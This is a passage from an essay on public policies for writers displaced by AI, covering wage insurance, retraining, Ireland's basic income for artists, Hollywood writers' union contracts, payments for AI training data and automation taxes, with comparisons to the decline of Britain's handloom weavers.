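The most useful single measure would be the total amount that clients and employers pay writers each year, adjusted for inflation. The same measure for weavers would have shown the collapse by 1820. Official American pay statistics cannot provide this total for writers because they leave out the self-employed.

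## Policies for displaced knowledge workers

From 2002 to 2022 the US government paid some workers aged 50 or over half of what they lost by taking a lower-paid job. Economists who studied the scheme found that it got people back to work sooner and more than paid for itself. Britain's handloom weavers had no such scheme. Their pay fell, older weavers could not change trades, other work was scarce, and weavers had no say in the decisions of Parliament or their employers. Most policies for displaced workers address only one or two of these problems.

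### Wage insurance

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied the American version, which belonged to a programme for people who had lost work to foreign competition. The programme offered retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or over could instead take a new job and receive, for up to two years:

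yearly payment = ½ × (old wage − new wage)

Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would get $5,000 a year. Payments stopped once they totaled $10,000, and anyone who earned over $50,000 in the new job got nothing.

The payment makes a mediocre job offer more attractive. In this example, a $40,000 job brings in $45,000 a year for two years. Going back to work sooner also protects pay, because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for longer.

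Hyman and colleagues used records of 76,500 people at about 1,000 firms to compare workers who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which could make older workers look less employable than they are. To correct for this, they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whom the government had refused entry to the programme.

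Workers who qualified for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The effect disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the payments. That was about a quarter more than the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. Nearly all of the gain came from spending less time out of work. There was no sign that people settled for lower wages, and the scheme worked about as well where unemployment was high as where it was low.

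Hyman and colleagues estimate that the scheme cost the government about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and saved it about $10,800 through higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits. A general scheme would probably save less when someone found work early, because ordinary unemployment benefits run out after 26 weeks in most states, while people in the trade programme could draw them for up to three years.

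A bigger worry is that wage insurance may not work as well on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of Americans who made a new claim for unemployment benefits were eligible for it, and employers did not know which ones. If every displaced worker had it, employers could offer lower wages and let the government make up half of the difference. Parish allowances in the weaving districts had the same weakness.

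Eligibility rules also matter. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of lost wages but had only modest effects, partly because people had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. In Germany few people claimed, perhaps because they had to apply before starting the new job.

The American scheme would not have covered most writers. A typical salaried writer who moved to a typical job in another field would earn just over the old limit of $50,000 and get nothing. Without that limit, the writer would be paid at a rate of about $13,000 a year and reach the $10,000 cap within ten months. Freelancers have no single wage to insure and often no clear date on which they lost their work. A government could use their average income from several years of tax returns, but it would still have to distinguish freelancers who had lost clients from those who had chosen to work less.

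Wage insurance would have done little for the weavers, because it insures a worker's most recent wage. A weaver who left for farm work in 1806 would have gone from 240 pence a week to about 115, and a scheme that covered half the loss would have paid him about 62 pence. By 1820 the average weaver earned 99 pence, so one who left then would have had no loss to insure. Translators whose agencies cut their rates a little every year are in the same position. Wage insurance is much better suited to a salaried editor who is laid off from a well-paid job.

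### Retraining and relocation

Retraining is meant for people who can't get other work because they lack the skills. Hyman and colleagues note that studies of job training for adults often find modest benefits relative to the cost, but the training in the American trade programme did better. An earlier study by Hyman found that each dollar of net government spending on it was worth $2.70 to workers. The figure for unemployment benefits is usually between 40 cents and a dollar.

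The trade programme was expensive, though. It spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, mostly on training and the longer benefits that went with it. The average recipient of wage insurance got about $5,600.

Training fails most often for older workers, who have fewer years left to use it. It also fails when people cannot afford to go without pay during the course, or when they train for the wrong job, which AI makes more likely. If a course costs a writer $20,000, including lost earnings, and raises pay by $4,000 a year, it pays for itself in five years. If AI halves that gain after two years, recovering the cost takes eight years in total, which is too long for many people in their late fifties.

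There is a case for short courses that prepare displaced workers for jobs that require physical presence or that the law reserves for qualified people. However, many of these jobs, such as nursing, take years to learn. Young people who have not yet entered an occupation can adjust more easily, as they did when telephone companies automated their exchanges. Steering students away from a shrinking occupation is cheaper than retraining them later, provided someone can tell which occupations are shrinking.

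The other option is to move people to the work, as the emigration scheme of 1827 proposed for the weavers. But relocation helps only when suitable jobs exist elsewhere. AI affects writers in every town at once, and the health care jobs expected in the United States will be nearly everywhere, so most writers would need a new qualification more than help with moving. Older workers may also not want to move. Those who qualified for wage insurance were no more likely than others to take a job in another county.

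### Unemployment benefits and Ireland's income for artists

Unemployment benefits work best in a slump, when the old job or one like it may come back, and less well when an occupation is shrinking for good. The average American payment used by Hyman and colleagues comes to about $390 a week, roughly a quarter of what the median salaried writer earns. Most writers are self-employed and usually cannot claim it.

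Ireland has tried paying artists, including writers, whether or not they have lost work. In a pilot that began in 2022, the government chose 2,000 eligible applicants at random and paid each €325 a week for three years. The random selection makes the results unusually reliable, since the artists who missed out should have been similar to the recipients at the start.

*Basic Income for the Arts*, a report by Ireland's Department of Culture, Communications and Sport, found that after two years, artists who received a basic income were spending 11 hours a week more on their art than the comparison group. They were also less anxious and better able to make ends meet.

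The payments came to about €101 million. The department's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million* (2025) reports a net cost of just under €72 million, citing a study by the consultancy Alma Economics. The study valued the benefits at more than €100 million, but almost €80 million of that was the estimated value of better psychological wellbeing. Without it, the benefits would have been far below the cost. The recipients also reported their own wellbeing, and they had an interest in the scheme continuing. I would not dismiss the improvement, but a government should not expect this policy to save money.

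The government has now made the scheme permanent. According to the department's *Minister O’Donovan announces the New Basic Income for the Arts scheme*, the government planned to start paying a new group of 2,000 artists before the end of 2026, on the same terms and with a three-month taper at the end. Smithsonian Magazine's *Ireland Launches Its Permanent Income for the Arts Scheme* reports that artists selected in 2026 cannot reapply in 2029, so even those selected get only a few years of support.

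A flat payment avoids the main fault of the parish allowances, which was that they made up for cuts in weavers' rates. An Irish writer whose publisher cuts a fee gets the same €325 as before, so the state does not make up the difference. But the payment encourages people to stay in the occupation and produce more. The extra work hardly affects rates when 2,000 artists receive the payment. If every freelance writer received it, the extra work could push rates down, much as weavers' longer hours lowered theirs.

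### Why Hollywood writers' rates held

In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, the union for American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days. Michigan Public (2023) reported that 99 per cent of voting members then approved a contract that raised pay and set rules for AI. Under these rules, studios could not require writers to use AI or let AI-written material reduce a writer's credit.

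The next contract, which runs until May 2030, passed in April 2026 with 90 per cent of the vote (WGA, 2026). According to the WGA's summary, most minimum rates rise by 1.5 per cent in the first year and 3 per cent in each of the next three, or about 11 per cent in total. The contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI. It also requires studios to notify the union if they license writers' scripts for training a commercial AI system. The union can ask to discuss payment, but the studios do not have to agree to any.

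The weavers asked for minimum rates for decades and never got them. Hollywood screenwriters have minimum rates that hold, even though their union does not limit how many people want to write films. The main studios all sign the same contract, so a studio cannot undercut its rivals by paying writers less. Union members may not write for companies that have not signed. Work outside the contract does not count towards their union health insurance, which gives them another reason to refuse it. A film's credits name its writers, which makes undercutting hard to hide, whereas nobody could tell from a piece of calico who had woven it or for how much.

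None of this guarantees that there will be work. WGA figures show that 1,651 screenwriters had work in the first nine months of 2024, 15 per cent fewer than in the same months of 2022, while screenwriters' total earnings fell by only 6 per cent. Average earnings therefore rose by about 10 per cent, from $183,000 to $202,000, perhaps partly because the lowest-paid writers dropped out. In the union's western branch, the number of members with any earnings in 2025 was 27 per cent below the peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report.

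AI probably had little to do with most of this. Studios had ordered an unusually large number of series for their streaming services and then cut back. TheWrap (2024) reports that the union blamed both this contraction and the strike for a fall of almost a third in writers' earnings in 2023. A minimum rate protects the pay of people who have work but does nothing for those without it. The 2026 contract goes a little further by requiring more programmes to employ at least two writers during production, besides the head writer.

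The contract also binds only the companies that sign it. If audiences come to like AI-written series from companies that have not signed, work could move from the studios to those companies, as silk weaving moved from Spitalfields to Manchester.

Copywriters would find it much harder to do what the WGA did. Their clients include millions of small businesses, most of their work is anonymous, and American competition law generally forbids independent freelancers from agreeing on prices. Even if the law changed, a minimum rate would fail wherever clients accept AI drafts. In the earlier example, an edited AI article costs $41, so a union that set a minimum of $100 for an article written without AI would lose nearly every client who saw no difference between the two. Minimum rates are more promising for workers with few potential employers who need a person to do the job, such as court interpreters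 and reporters at large newspapers.

### Payment for training data

Writers' work is also an input to AI, which gives writers a claim the weavers never had. The largest payment so far comes from a lawsuit against Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) reports that a federal judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement on 20 July 2026.

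Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement covers 482,460 works, and rights holders claimed 91.3 per cent of them (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The payment is about $3,100 per title after legal fees (Veltman, *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, 2026). Self-published authors keep all of it, while traditionally published authors by default split it equally with their publisher and receive about $1,550. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a first instalment of $2,203.56 per title went out in late November.

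That $1,550 is about a week's pay for the median salaried American writer. By comparison, one MP in 1835 suggested six years' pay for each weaver.

The settlement resolved the piracy claim that remained after the court ruled that training AI on lawfully acquired books was fair use, which needs no permission. It was not meant to compensate writers for lost work, and it covers only Anthropic's copying up to August 2025. Authors can still sue over later conduct or over what the models produce, but a company that buys its books can avoid the piracy claim.

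Licences offer a more regular source of income. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft offers authors $5,000 to train AI on their books*, Microsoft offered $5,000 per book for a three-year licence to train AI on HarperCollins titles. Authors who accept get half, or about $830 a year. The Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal* argues that this gives the publisher far too much, because training rights belong to the author. In Britain, licensing bodies announced a collective licence in April 2025 that would pay writers when AI developers use their work, according to The Express Tribune's *UK authors get a slice of the AI pie* (2025). Collective licences can reach writers whom no AI company would approach individually, but each writer's share may be tiny. For example, a £10 million fund divided among 100,000 writers would pay £100 each.

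These payments depend on what people have published, which has little to do with how much work they lose. An author with ten old novels and a secure teaching job could receive far more than a copywriter who has lost every client. Licences also would not protect writers' rates by making AI more expensive, because the model is such a small part of the cost of an edited article.

### Taxing, slowing and steering AI

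A tax on automation has the same weakness. A tax that doubled the price of the AI draft in the $41 article would raise the unaided writer's pay by only 20 cents an hour. Restoring the original price of $200 would require a tax of $159 an article, which would give clients a strong incentive to hide their use of AI.

Such a tax makes more sense for machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers. Suppose a task costs $100 by hand and $98 by machine. A 3 per cent tax on the machine would keep the worker in the job, and the economy would give up a saving of only $2. Existing taxes often encourage automation instead. An American employer who pays a $100 wage also owes $7.65 in payroll tax, so a machine that costs $105 is cheaper for the employer than the worker, even though it uses more resources.

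A tax on automation is hard to design because governments must decide what counts as automation. An editor and a publisher who has dismissed the editor may use the same model in the same way, and a tax on the model would fall on both. Governments could instead cut payroll taxes, which makes people cheaper to employ and doesn't require a definition of automation. They would have to replace the lost revenue, for example with a tax on profits. Ricardo's warning that capital would go abroad applies to that tax too, although a government can still tax what foreign AI companies sell to its residents.

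Slowing deployment would give workers more time to change occupations. In Fan's model of the American labour market, for someone who loses $20,000 a year, switching recovers over $3,000 more of that loss when automation is gradual than in the early years of fast automation. But customers would pay for the delay. If the law required a qualified translator to spend an hour checking a machine translation, the price might rise from $1 to $41. That may be worth paying for a hospital's consent form, where a mistake could injure someone, but not for a hotel's website. Such rules are therefore best suited to texts where a human check has value beyond preserving a job.

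Slowing the decline of an occupation can also do harm if newcomers keep entering it, as they did in weaving after pay had collapsed. Anyone who does this should also publish what people in the occupation now earn, as John Bowring suggested for the weavers in 1835.

Acemoglu and Johnson favour the more ambitious approach of steering AI towards tools that create new tasks for people. The aim is to avoid the shortage of other work that the weavers faced. For example, a developer might build a program that searches thousands of council documents and shows a local reporter which meetings to attend, instead of one that replaces the reporter.

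It is hard to know in advance whether an AI tool will replace workers or help them do more. A search tool that helps one reporter cover five towns could also let the newspaper dismiss four others. General-purpose models make prediction harder, because the same model can replace a beginner and help an expert. But governments could test tools without having to predict every use. They buy a lot of software for schools, courts and hospitals, and they could pay for trials that compare how well staff work with different tools, then buy the ones that let staff do more. This would influence only part of the market, and it would help the next generation more than displaced writers, as new work usually does.

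### Matching policies to speed

The best mix depends on which of the three cases for writers comes closest to what happens.

| Speed | What goes wrong | Policies that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Pay falls while numbers hold up | Minimum rates where a union can enforce them; published pay data |
| Middle | Beginners find few openings and established writers leave | Wage insurance that includes freelancers; short retraining; paid places for beginners |
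| Fast | Many people need other work at once | Longer income support; slower deployment where human checks matter |

If displacement is slow, most writers keep working, and few would qualify for wage insurance because their rates fall gradually, with no clear break. Bargaining addresses falling rates more directly. Slow displacement also leaves time for steering to have some effect.

In the middle case, governments would need to help people who never got a first job. Wage insurance and unemployment benefits only help people who have lost a job, and copyright payments only help those who have published something. A hiring subsidy could reach beginners, but much of it would be wasted on people whom employers would have hired anyway. About 11,900 people a year now join the American occupation, and in the middle case only half as many would. If the government paid employers $15,000 for each beginner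 and this brought recruitment back to its old level, it would spend about $180 million a year. Half of the recruits would have been hired without the subsidy, so each additional beginner would cost $30,000. This might be worth it for investigative reporters or medical translators, whose skills take years to build and may still be needed, but for routine copywriting it would encourage young people to enter a failing trade.

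Fast displacement would strain most of these policies. The United States has about 19 million office and administrative workers. If a tenth of them lost their jobs in one year and all took lower-paid work, wage insurance at the old average of $5,600 per worker would cost over $10 billion. The entire trade programme never spent more than $1 billion in a year. Wage insurance would also pay for itself less easily, because with 1.9 million people looking for work at once, someone who finds a job sooner may be taking it from someone else. Retraining would have the same problem if everyone trained for the same few occupations. Income support is the safer choice here despite its cost, because it does not depend on jobs being available.

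Governments would have to prepare aid for displaced workers beforehand. The Royal Commission on the handloom weavers took about four years to report, and in the fast case about three-quarters of American writing jobs would disappear in that time. Rules that start payments automatically would avoid the wait. The United States already extends unemployment benefits in recessions, and it could also extend them when employment in an occupation falls by more than, say, a tenth in a year. For freelancers, who seldom appear in employment figures, the trigger would have to be a fall in the income they report for tax.
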